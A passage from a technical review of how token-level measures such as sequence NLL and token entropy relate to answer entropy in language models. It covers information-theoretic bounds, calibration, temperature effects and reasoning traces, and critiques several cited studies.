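The same expression appears in Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a quantity can be when a guess about it is rarely wrong. The proof in *Quantum information theory* also begins by distinguishing a right guess from a wrong one. Here, the guess is the answer given in the response.

The table gives the highest possible answer entropy for several values of $p$:

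| Sequence NLL (bits) | Probability of the response | Limit with 4 categories (bits) | Limit with 100 categories (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 2.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 4.31 |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 5.78 |

With four categories, an NLL of 2 bits puts no useful upper limit on the entropy, which can't exceed 2 bits anyway. The limit also depends on the number of categories, $K$, which includes any category for refusals or unreadable replies. For an open question without a fixed number of answers, the entropy has no upper limit, since even the last 1% of probability could be spread over arbitrarily many answers.

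Sequence NLL sets no corresponding lower limit on answer entropy. The 1,024 equally probable sentences naming Edinburgh had an answer entropy of zero, while 1,024 equally probable sentences that each gave a different answer would have the same NLLs and an answer entropy of 10 bits. A high sequence NLL can therefore occur with either a high or a low answer entropy, whereas a low sequence NLL can rule out a high answer entropy.

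This formula gives the 0.37-bit limit in the earlier example of Ciosek and colleagues' method when $p$ is the combined probability of several wordings.

No model can violate the bound, so it also serves as a check on published figures. Mudgal's example, which pairs a near-certain "D" with samples spread over four letters, violates it.

### Why a low mean NLL guarantees much less

The bound depends on the probability of the whole response. A response of $T$ tokens with a mean NLL of $m$ bits has probability $2^{-mT}$, which shrinks as the response gets longer even if $m$ stays the same. At 0.05 bits per token, a 20-token response has probability 0.5, and a 200-token response has probability 0.001. With four categories, the bound guarantees nothing for the 200-token response, because its probability is far below 1/4.

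In general, the bound applies only if $m \le \log_2(K)/T$. With four categories and 200 tokens, the mean NLL has to be at most 0.01 bits, which means a geometric mean token probability above 99.3%. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) report a case near this level in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. Llama 3.1 8B gives an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* about 99% probability per token, because it memorised the book in training. Even so, they calculate that a random sample would depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens on average.

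In such cases, the missing probability may belong to other phrasings of the same answer or to other answers, and the mean NLL does not distinguish between them. When a model reasons before it answers, nearly all the tokens are in the reasoning trace, so the bound on the full text is almost always useless.

### Adding up token entropies

There is a second way to reach $H(Y)$, through token entropy instead of surprisal. If $H_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$, the chain rule gives

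$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}[H_1] + \mathbb{E}[H_2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[H_T],$$

where the expectation at each position runs over all the texts that the model could have written up to that point. Shorter responses count as having zero entropy after they end.

Herbold and Lemmerich express this as a sampling tree, in which every node is a partial text and every branch is a possible next token. The entropy of the responses is calculated over the whole tree, while the token entropies along one response are calculated over a single path. In their example, the model is about equally likely to begin its response with "foo" or "bar". Suppose the split is exactly even, and that after "foo" the other 99 tokens are certain, while after "bar" each of them is an even choice between two. The token entropies add up to 1 bit along the "foo" path and 100 bits along any "bar" path. The entropy of the responses is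 the average of these totals, 50.5 bits, which is far from either one. If "foo" and "bar" are the answers and the rest is phrasing, the answer entropy is 1 bit.

Yang and colleagues call the total along one path the realised entropy. Its average over many sampled responses estimates $H(Y)$, as the average NLL does, so it also includes uncertainty about the wording.

The chain rule adds token entropies together, whereas mean token entropy divides their sum by the response's length. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free Lunch Uncertainty* that this division removes the difference between a long uncertain response and a short one. They ran 32 partial responses in parallel on 500 competition mathematics problems, averaged the token entropies at each step and added up the averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, this sum predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.866.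 Dividing it by the number of steps lowered the AUROC to 0.390, which is worse than chance. Response length alone reached 0.852, so for this model the division probably removed mostly information about length.

Herbold and Lemmerich's framework also separates choices that a single "entropy" figure may not show. A filter selects the part of the tree to measure, such as all complete outputs for one prompt. An objective determines which texts count as the same. Requiring identical text gives the entropy of responses, sorting texts into clusters gives semantic entropy, and graded similarity gives measures like kernel language entropy. Another filter describes how to estimate the result, for example by random sampling or by following only the most probable branches. Herbold and Lemmerich do not include negative log-likelihood but note that it would be easy to add.

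One of these estimation filters keeps the most probable tokens at each step until they cover a chosen share of the probability. Herbold and Lemmerich value this filter for its known coverage, since a fixed number of tokens might cover very little. But the guarantee applies to each step separately, so it weakens for whole responses as they get longer. Keeping 95% at each of 20 steps guarantees only 36% of the probability of whole responses.

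The printed formula for clusters gives every response the total probability of its cluster and then rescales over responses, so a cluster is counted once for each of its wordings. If each response is treated as a single step, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" get weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, and the entropy is 1.24 bits. The semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, which requires summing over clusters and counting each one once.

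The most important addition is the last stage of the tree, in which a person or another model interprets the response. Herbold and Lemmerich observe that researchers have hardly studied the uncertainty of this stage. The identity above assumed that each response belongs to exactly one category. If a language model sorts the responses and its verdict on the same text can vary, the identity becomes

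$$H(A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) + H(A \mid Y),$$

where the new term, $H(A \mid Y)$, is the uncertainty about the category once the response is known. Answer entropy can then exceed the expected NLL. Suppose a model always responds "It depends on the dose" to a yes-or-no question, and the sorter marks this as "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The entropy of the responses is zero, but the measured answer entropy is 1 bit, all of it due to the sorter. Running the sorter twice on the same responses would expose the problem.

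### What happens in long generated texts

In a long text that a model has sampled itself, mean NLL and mean token entropy almost coincide. This is a version of the asymptotic equipartition property, a classic result of information theory. The simplest form concerns symbols drawn independently from one fixed distribution and is a consequence of the law of large numbers. In a language model, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the simple form does not apply. Mudireddy and colleagues proved that for a response of $T$ tokens with mean token entropy $\bar H$ along the same response,

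$$P\big(\,|\text{mean NLL} - \bar H| > \epsilon\,\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty,$$

for every $\epsilon > 0$. They assume only that the nonzero token probabilities stay above some tiny minimum, such as one in ten billion.

Whatever the model has written so far, the expected surprisal of the next token is the token entropy at that position. The difference between the two therefore averages zero at every step, and the differences at separate steps are uncorrelated, so they tend to cancel over a long answer but hardly at all over a two-word one. If the difference is typically 2 bits per token, the mean NLL will be within about 0.2 bits of the mean token entropy after 100 tokens and within about 0.02 bits after 10,000.

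*Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties to Generative AI* (Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll, 2026) compared the two quantities in 583 texts from Llama and Gemma models and found that the final differences clustered tightly around zero. Because the convergence is already proven, such experiments mainly check the software and show how quickly it happens. Yang and colleagues found that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the mean NLL shrank rapidly within the first ten tokens. They use the result to save computation by replacing token entropies with NLLs in long responses.

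Under the theorem, a response's mean NLL approaches the mean token entropy of that same response, which may be far from the average over all responses. In the "foo" and "bar" example, a "foo" response has a mean NLL of 0.01 bits and a "bar" response has 1 bit, while the average is about 0.5. No response's mean NLL comes near this average, however long the response gets. Yang and colleagues therefore average over 50 sampled responses per prompt.

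The NLL of a long response doesn't reveal the answer entropy either. The differences between NLL and token entropy cancel in the mean, but the total difference keeps growing, to about 20 bits after 100 tokens in the numerical example and 200 bits after 10,000. The answer entropy of a four-option question is at most 2 bits, which is too small to detect against this noise. When long responses all have about the same mean token entropy, they also have about the same mean NLL, whether they give the model's favourite answer or a rare one. This near-equality is the source of the name "equipartition".

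### Text from people and from other models

These results hold only if the model itself generated the text. For text from any other source, the expected NLL is a cross-entropy, the average of the model's surprisals weighted by the source's probabilities. It can be higher or lower than the model's entropy. For example, a model that gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If people use both words equally often, the expected NLL on human text is 1.74 bits. If they always use the first word, it is 0.15 bits.

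Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's mean NLL was well above its mean token entropy on an article from *Harper's Magazine*, but below it on the memorised *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt.

When the two quantities agree, the model has a property called entropy calibration. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) introduced the idea and showed that the entropy of generated text drifts upward as the text gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, define the calibration error as

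$$\big|\,H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[\text{sequence NLL}]\,\big|,$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the log loss, the quantity that a model learns to reduce when it trains on human text.

They measured both for base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories or programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. In the models' own continuations, the entropy per token was much higher and kept rising.

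Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. In training, the model always continues real text, but in generation it continues its own. Once it produces a token that was rare in training, it is continuing unfamiliar text and becomes less certain about what follows. More training data helps only slowly, because human language always contains further rare words and ideas. In the newer model families, the calibration error scaled with model size to the power of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At a power of −0.1, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data.

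Instruction tuning and lower temperatures both reduced the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In some of the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy fell below the log loss, so their output is less varied than their fit to human text justifies. For these models, the NLL of a human-written reference answer may be high even when their own responses hardly vary.

Yang and colleagues report the opposite trend, with entropy per token usually falling over the course of a response in both base and tuned models. One likely reason is that they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together covered 90% of the probability, and calculated entropy over those tokens. This excluded the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues, who kept the full distribution for their base models, blame for the drift. The tasks also differed, so the sampling settings may not explain the whole disagreement.

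The same caution applies when one model scores another's text, which is tempting when a service such as GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll collected 444 such comparisons. The cross-entropy averaged 4.13 bits per token and ranged from 0.65 to 8.35, depending on the pair of models and the text. The NLL was often far above the scoring model's token entropy, even when the two models were the small and large versions of Gemma. An open-weight model's NLL for a response from GPT-6 Astra would therefore measure how improbable the text is under the open model, and GPT-6 Astra's answer entropy could be higher or lower than that.

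## How closely do the two agree when a model answers directly?

Studies of models that answer directly, without a long reasoning trace, rarely report the correlation between answer entropy and token-level NLL. Zhu and colleagues report it, but for a reasoning model. Most of the evidence on direct answers concerns related quantities, and measurement faults probably affect some of it. It helps to know first how closely the two measures can agree without such faults.

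### The agreement to expect from one-word answers

When a model answers yes-or-no questions in a single token, each answer has only one wording, so the expected NLL equals the answer entropy on every question. But the NLL of one sampled answer depends on which answer is drawn. If every split of probability between yes and no is equally common across the questions, its Pearson correlation with answer entropy is only 0.37. Averaging the NLLs of ten sampled answers raises the correlation to 0.79. The NLL of the greedy answer has a correlation of 0.92 and ranks the questions in exactly the same order as answer entropy.

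With more than two options, the greedy answer's NLL no longer ranks questions in exactly the same order as answer entropy. If the top option of four has a probability of 0.5, its NLL is 1 bit. The answer entropy can then range from 1 bit, when one other option has the rest of the probability, to 1.79 bits, when the other three share it equally.

The correlation also depends on how much answer entropy varies across questions, which differs greatly between models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain on about 90% of its multiple-choice questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were certain on only 20% to 30%. Gemma's answer entropy is zero on all the questions where it was certain, so a correlation would depend heavily on the remaining 10%. The same token-level measure could therefore have very different correlations with answer entropy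 in two models, even if it works equally well in both.

### Predicting answer entropy from one response

The most useful measurements come from the task of entity linking. In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025) gave five open-weight models a table and asked which entry in Wikidata, a public database, matched one of its cells, such as "Hyde" in a column of counties. The model had to copy the right candidate, including its description and type, from a list. Bono and colleagues collected ten responses at temperature 1 for each of about 2,000 cells and computed the answer entropy.

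They then trained a regression model to predict that entropy from a single response. Its inputs were the highest token probability and the token entropy at each of the first ten positions. Training required repeated responses but did not require knowing the correct answers, and the predictions stabilised after training on 10% to 20% of the dataset.

For all five models, perplexity was worse than the trained predictor at flagging cells that the model usually got wrong. The predictor did almost as well as the ten-response entropy for the two most accurate models, but less well for the other three. Bono and colleagues plot the rank correlations between the single-response measures and the ten-response entropy but don't give the values. The highest mark on the axis is 0.6, so even the best correlations were probably moderate.

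Perplexity probably does poorly here because it averages over positions that have little to do with the choice. In the Hyde example, two candidates are called Hyde County, and only the description distinguishes the one in South Dakota from the one in North Carolina. The model can give the first tokens of the response high probability even when its probability is split between the two counties, and once it has chosen, it only copies the rest of the candidate. A predictor that receives each position separately can learn where the choices usually occur. For TableLlama, a model trained for work with tables, the entropy over the first token of ten responses had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the entropy over the full responses. The correlation was 0.79 with the first four tokens and 0.96 with the first ten.

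The same experiment shows how noisy a small sample is. Entropy computed from two responses, each cut off after ten tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ten-response entropy. A single-response score with a correlation of 0.6 would therefore match the ten-response entropy nearly as well as sampling twice does.

Bono and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of different answers that appeared for each cell, so their score measures how evenly the responses divide among those answers. In their examples, a 5–3–2 split of the ten responses scores 0.649 and a 4–3–2–1 split scores 0.639, although the unscaled entropies are 1.49 and 1.85 bits. The results might differ for unscaled answer entropy, which also rises with the number of answers.

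*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more indirect evidence by comparing the confidence that Qwen2.5-14B states in words with two internal measures on classification tasks. Confidence based on token probabilities correlated positively with stated confidence in 15 of 16 settings. Low entropy over the options correlated more weakly with stated confidence, and often negatively. The two internal measures could still agree closely with each other. If one has a correlation of 0.1 with stated confidence and the other −0.1, the correlation between them can be as high as 0.98.

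### Near-zero token entropy beside a wide spread of answers

Mudgal reports the most extreme mismatch. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. The 35 combinations come from seven pairings of a small model with a larger one, but the pairings use only four small models, so only 20 combinations of small model and dataset are distinct. Only Llama-3.2-1B showed any visible variation, with a maximum of 0.026 bits. A measure that is almost always near zero cannot track answer entropy, so it matters whether these values are real.

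The model that generated "D" with zero token entropy gave four different answers in five samples, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. Mudgal describes multiple-choice responses of two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999. Five tokens at 0.999 give the response a probability of 0.995, and the bound from the previous section then limits the entropy over four options to about 0.05 bits. At that probability, the chance that three or more of five samples would differ from "D" is about one in 800,000. The zero token entropy and the 1.92 bits therefore can't describe the same sampling distribution.

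Longer responses don't resolve the conflict. Mudgal gives lengths of 30 to 120 tokens elsewhere in the paper, and averaging over that many tokens could partly hide uncertainty about the answer letter. But even at the maximum length of 128 tokens, a mean that rounds to 0.000 bits allows a total of at most 0.064 bits, which limits the answer entropy to about 0.33 bits for a greedy response.

Mudgal does not discuss the conflict, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation is that the single response and the five samples used different settings. For example, the program could have generated the single response at a temperature near zero and read the probabilities after applying that temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, a 40/20/20/20 split over four letters puts almost all the probability on one letter, and the entropy rounds to zero. Samples at 0.7, the temperature Mudgal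 states, would still vary. A different prompt for the samples could have a similar effect.

Two other settings cannot be the cause. Mudgal used top-p filtering at 0.95. If that filter reduced the entropy to zero, one token must have had at least 95% of the probability, and the same filter would have made all the samples identical. Mudgal also computed entropy over only the 20 most probable tokens, but 20 is more than enough to include the four answer letters.

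The program also seems to have misread some answers. One yes-or-no question has a reported answer entropy of 1.371 bits, although two categories allow at most 1 bit. That figure matches a 3–1–1 split, so the program must have counted at least one of the five responses as neither yes nor no. Llama-3.2-1B also scored 0% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would get about half right. Misreading could exaggerate small differences between responses, but identical responses would still get the same letter, so it can't explain the spread on its own. The zeros can't count as evidence about small models until someone repeats the experiment with token probabilities and samples from the same settings.

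A model can also give each token a high probability and still produce varied output when the variety is within one response. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) told eight models to write long lists of numbers with given frequencies, such as 70% twos and 10% each of ones, threes and fours. Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two DeepSeek models generally gave one number a probability above 0.9 at each step, yet their lists contained a mixture of numbers. For example, a model that writes "1, 2, 1, 2" can give every token a high probability even though half its list is ones. Answer entropy measures differences between separate responses, so variety within one list is not evidence that the two measures disagree.

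Gu and colleagues also compared each number's average token probability with its frequency in the finished list. The average gap was between 0.003 and 0.040, depending on the model and task. Probability theory requires close agreement here, because a token's expected count is the sum of its probabilities over all the steps.

### First-token probabilities and the written answer

The two measures can also refer to different answers when one of them uses only the first-token probabilities of the option labels. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the most probable label matched the option the model chose in its full written response, using six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. On 414 opinion questions, it reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B.

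Some responses began with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the opinion questions. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between the first-token method and the written answers for most models, but did not remove it. Giving an example of the format could increase the mismatch. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

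Wang, Ma and colleagues also asked each opinion question with the options in ten different orders and computed the entropy of the ten answers. They did this once with the first-token choices and once with the written answers. These are the results for the least restrictive instruction:

| Model | Entropy of first-token choices | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 |
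| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 |

Llama 2 7B is the least consistent model by its first tokens and the most consistent by its written answers. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.5. Refusals probably account for part of this disagreement. If a model refuses a question in every option order, its written-answer entropy is zero, even if its most probable label changes every time.

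A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), varied the prompts and found that written answers were more stable than first-token choices. The two were about equally stable only when they matched, which happened for just one tested model, a version of Mistral. The paper recommends inspecting the written answer directly. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may approximate how often each answer would appear if the query were repeated, but warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment.

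The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about current models. Checking whether the labels match the written answers is still worthwhile and requires only a few written responses per question. If they disagree, a correlation between first-token NLL and the entropy of written answers compares two different choices.

### What temperature changes

Lowering the temperature can remove all visible variation from a set of answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to name one destination from about 300 airports. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 responses named ORD, the code for Chicago O'Hare, so the answer entropy was zero. At a temperature of 1, it was 0.18 bits, equivalent to a split of about 97/3 between two airports. If a single token decides the airport, the second airport's chance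 falls from about 3% at temperature 1 to less than one in ten million at 0.2, so the zero entropy reflects the temperature more than the model's certainty.

Temperature can change which answer is most common, even though it never changes how the tokens at one position rank by probability. Suppose that at temperature 1, answer X has one wording with probability 0.4 and answer Y has six wordings with probability 0.1 each, and the first token determines the wording. Y is then the more common answer, with 60% of samples to X's 40%. At temperature 0.5, X is more common, with 73% to Y's 27%, because a lower temperature shifts probability toward the single most probable wording. If a researcher samples answers at one temperature and computes NLL at another, this difference alone may make the two measures rank questions differently.

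Bono and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on 200 cells. Answer entropy flagged errors best at moderate temperatures. At low temperatures, the responses varied too little to reveal any uncertainty, and at high temperatures, much of the variation was noise.

Instead of picking a temperature by convention, one can fit it to data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* does this by minimising a token-level loss, such as the NLL of reference answers, on a separate set of questions. It also tests a more flexible method, which trains a small network to choose a different temperature for every token. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B, with ten responses per question:

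| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | One fitted temperature | A temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.579 |

The more flexible method can adjust each token's probabilities separately, but it did worse on all three datasets and lost most of the gain on SQuAD. The proposed explanation is that it overfits to filler words, which affect the token-level loss but not the meaning of the answer. If so, a model's token-level loss can fall without its distribution over answers improving.

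### What training changes

Language models are trained to predict tokens, without reference to answer categories. Even so, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often well calibrated at the level of answers. They sampled responses at temperature 1, used another language model to reduce each one to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

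Their explanation is that a poorly calibrated model would have an easy way to reduce its loss. Suppose each question in a group has two possible answers, and the model puts 70% on the one it rates more likely but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that 70% to 60% would reduce the average loss from 1.004 to 0.971 bits per question. Training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn, but the model has to adjust its very first token according to how likely it is to end up giving each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict good calibration when a base model can easily predict its own distribution over answers before it starts writing.

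They prove one step of this argument in full: for any answer mapping, calibration is equivalent to the absence of improvements of this kind. For the other steps, they prove weaker statements. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any answer style.

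The entity-linking experiment gives some support to the idea that a model's answer distribution is partly available before the model generates anything. Bono and colleagues could predict answer entropy to some extent from the last tokens of the prompt. Their predictions improved sharply when they added the first tokens of the response.

Even when a model is well calibrated, the two measures can differ, because the sequence NLL also includes uncertainty about wording. Instruction tuning may reduce this uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task at temperature 1, with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode turned off. Entropy per token fell after tuning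 in all 12 comparisons. On mathematics, it fell from about 2.4 to 0.6 bits for Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed for Qwen3-8B.

They then examined how entropy per token relates to semantic diversity, measured as the average distance between vectors representing the responses. After adjusting for length, task and model family, each additional standard deviation of entropy was associated with an increase in diversity of 0.688 on a logit scale for base models and 2.011 for tuned models. For a response set with a diversity of 0.20, that would mean an increase to about 0.33 in a base model and 0.65 in a tuned one. The difference would fit the idea that tuning mainly removed uncertainty about wording, so that a larger share of the remaining uncertainty concerned meaning.

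The slope nearly tripled, though Cheng and colleagues describe it as a correlation. Tuned models have much less entropy per token, and if that entropy also varies over a narrower range, the same differences in diversity produce a steeper slope without a closer relation. Many of the responses were also long, and the experiment measured the distance between vectors rather than entropy over answer categories. It therefore doesn't test whether instruction tuning brings NLL and answer entropy closer together on short factual questions.

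## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model generates a trace, often thousands of tokens long, before it states its answer. The trace usually determines the answer, so the answer tokens have high probability even if another run would have produced a different answer. Answer entropy includes this variation between runs, but the NLL of the answer tokens leaves most of it out.

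### Splitting answer entropy at the end of the trace

Let $R$ be the reasoning trace and $A$ the answer. The chain rule gives the entropy of the two together in either order:

$$H(R) + H(A \mid R) = H(A) + H(R \mid A).$$

Subtracting $H(R \mid A)$ from both sides leaves

$$H(A) = \underbrace{H(A \mid R)}_{\text{left after the trace}} + \underbrace{H(R) - H(R \mid A)}_{I(A;R)}.$$

When answers are pooled across reasoning traces, their entropy equals the average entropy left once the trace is fixed, plus the mutual information between trace and answer. This is the formula for pooled question wordings, with the trace in place of the wording.

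Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to A and 40% to B, and after each finished trace the model gives that trace's answer a probability of 0.99. Over many runs, the model answers A 59.8% of the time, so the answer entropy is 0.97 bits. After any one trace, only 0.08 bits remain. The other 0.89 bits are the mutual information between the trace and the answer.

If the answer is a single letter, its NLL is 0.01 bits in 99% of responses and 6.64 bits in the rest, an average of 0.08 bits. Someone who checks the answer-span NLL of one response will almost always conclude that the model is nearly certain, even though its answers to the question split about 60/40.

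Averaged over many responses, the answer-span NLL converges to $H(A \mid R)$, plus any entropy of wording, rather than to the answer entropy $H(A)$, because each answer is scored after its own trace. Recovering $H(A)$ requires either counting the answers or averaging the answer probabilities over the traces before taking the entropy.

The NLL of the trace includes the missing 0.89 bits, but they are hard to pick out among the hundreds of bits that reflect how the model phrases and orders its reasoning.

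*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) also uses mutual information, to define how useful a trace is. In practice, it compares the model's mean token entropy over the correct answer with and without the trace. This differs from $I(A;R)$. For example, when a model multiplies two long numbers, its immediate guesses may be spread over many values while every trace ends in the same product. The trace is then very useful, but $I(A;R)$ is zero because the answer never varies between traces.

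### What happens to the answer tokens

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. They scored each uncertainty measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the measure ranks answers no better than chance and 1 if it puts every wrong answer below every right one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it:

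| Questions | Perplexity of one answer | Mean NLL of ten answers | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.498 → 0.176 | 0.515 → 0.322 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Expert-level exams (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.447 → 0.315 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.406 → 0.178 | 0.440 → 0.279 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.711 → 0.211 | 0.645 → 0.185 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

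The results in the middle column fit the split above. Without reasoning, the mean NLL of ten answers estimates the answer entropy plus the entropy of wording. With reasoning, it estimates only the entropy that remains after each trace. Mean NLL got worse with reasoning on all four datasets, although it uses the same number of samples as agreement. Agreement got worse only on pet breeds, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy.

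Answer tokens can stay uncertain after a model reasons. When Welch and colleagues replaced the prompted model with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons by default, the mean NLL of ten answers scored 0.556 on the expert-level exams, better than agreement, which scored 0.455.

Welch and colleagues also tested whether the model was simply repeating an answer already in its trace. For 3,900 OK-VQA questions, they masked every exact mention of the final answer in the trace and recomputed that answer's probability. Perplexity's score rose from 0.075 to 0.436, close to the 0.469 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.146. So on these questions, much of the high probability came from explicit mentions of the answer.

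They describe the result as overconfidence. Alternatively, the probability of the answer tokens may be a good measure of how strongly the reasoning trace implies the answer, and may mislead only when someone treats it as the model's certainty about the question.

### Where in the trace the answer settles

To find where in a response the uncertainty about the answer changes, one can cut the response off at each token and have the model complete it many times from there. With no tokens kept, the answers follow the model's ordinary answer distribution. As more tokens are kept, the entropy of the answers falls on average from $H(A)$ to $H(A \mid R)$, although it can rise at individual tokens.

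Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, which predates today's reasoning models but can reason step by step when prompted. They started from one response per question. At each position, they swapped in each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and sampled 30 completions for each. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

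One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The response then continued with "Mia", after which nearly every completion ended in Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Bigelow and colleagues call such positions forking tokens. Confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The response came from greedy decoding, so choosing the most probable token at each step led to an answer that was not the most common one.

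In a physics question, the model's uncertainty appeared in the answer itself. For the first digit of the acceleration, the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. Answer-span NLL would have reflected this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the actress.

A statistical test found at least one sudden shift in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on a coin-flip task. Some shifts occurred at tokens as ordinary as an opening parenthesis. Their sharpness is less certain than their existence, because Bigelow and colleagues weight each completion by its probability even though sampling already favours probable completions. A few short completions can therefore dominate a batch of 30.

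Most later studies use a method that takes less computation: they cut the reasoning trace short, add a phrase such as "the final answer is" and record the model's immediate answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every reasoning step. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) sampled eight such answers at each of several points and found that their entropy fell along the trace and was low at the end whether or not the final answer was correct. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that answer entropy can fall without the correct answer becoming more probable.

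A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning, which can differ greatly from the answer it would reach by continuing. Halfway through the long multiplication, forced answers may vary widely even if all completed traces would agree. A model can also be confident in an intermediate guess that it later rejects. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes when an answer becomes available from when the model commits to it, and excludes forced answers in which the model resumes its calculation.

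Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence in reasoning traces from three models. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its answer. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's traces, depending on the dataset, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's.

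For these figures, Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which the model was already correct without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Removing traces with small gains makes a clear jump more likely in those that remain.

They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and the rest of the trace was missing, and in 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the shares were 27% and 72%. The comparison is biased towards higher shares for the later changes, because the model still had the intact reasoning from before the boundary. Even so, changing 50% of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text did affect the answer.

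A model can also commit early to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the trace and kept it at every later checkpoint.

### Estimating answer entropy from one trace

If a single trace passes through periods of doubt, these might reveal how much the answers would vary over many traces. Zhu and colleagues tested this idea with the Entropy Area Score (EAS). After every token of a response, they insert the code that opens the box in which these models write their final answer, and compute the entropy of the next token. On a multiple-choice question, that token is the option letter, so the entropy describes the choice of answer rather than the next word of the trace. The score is the sum

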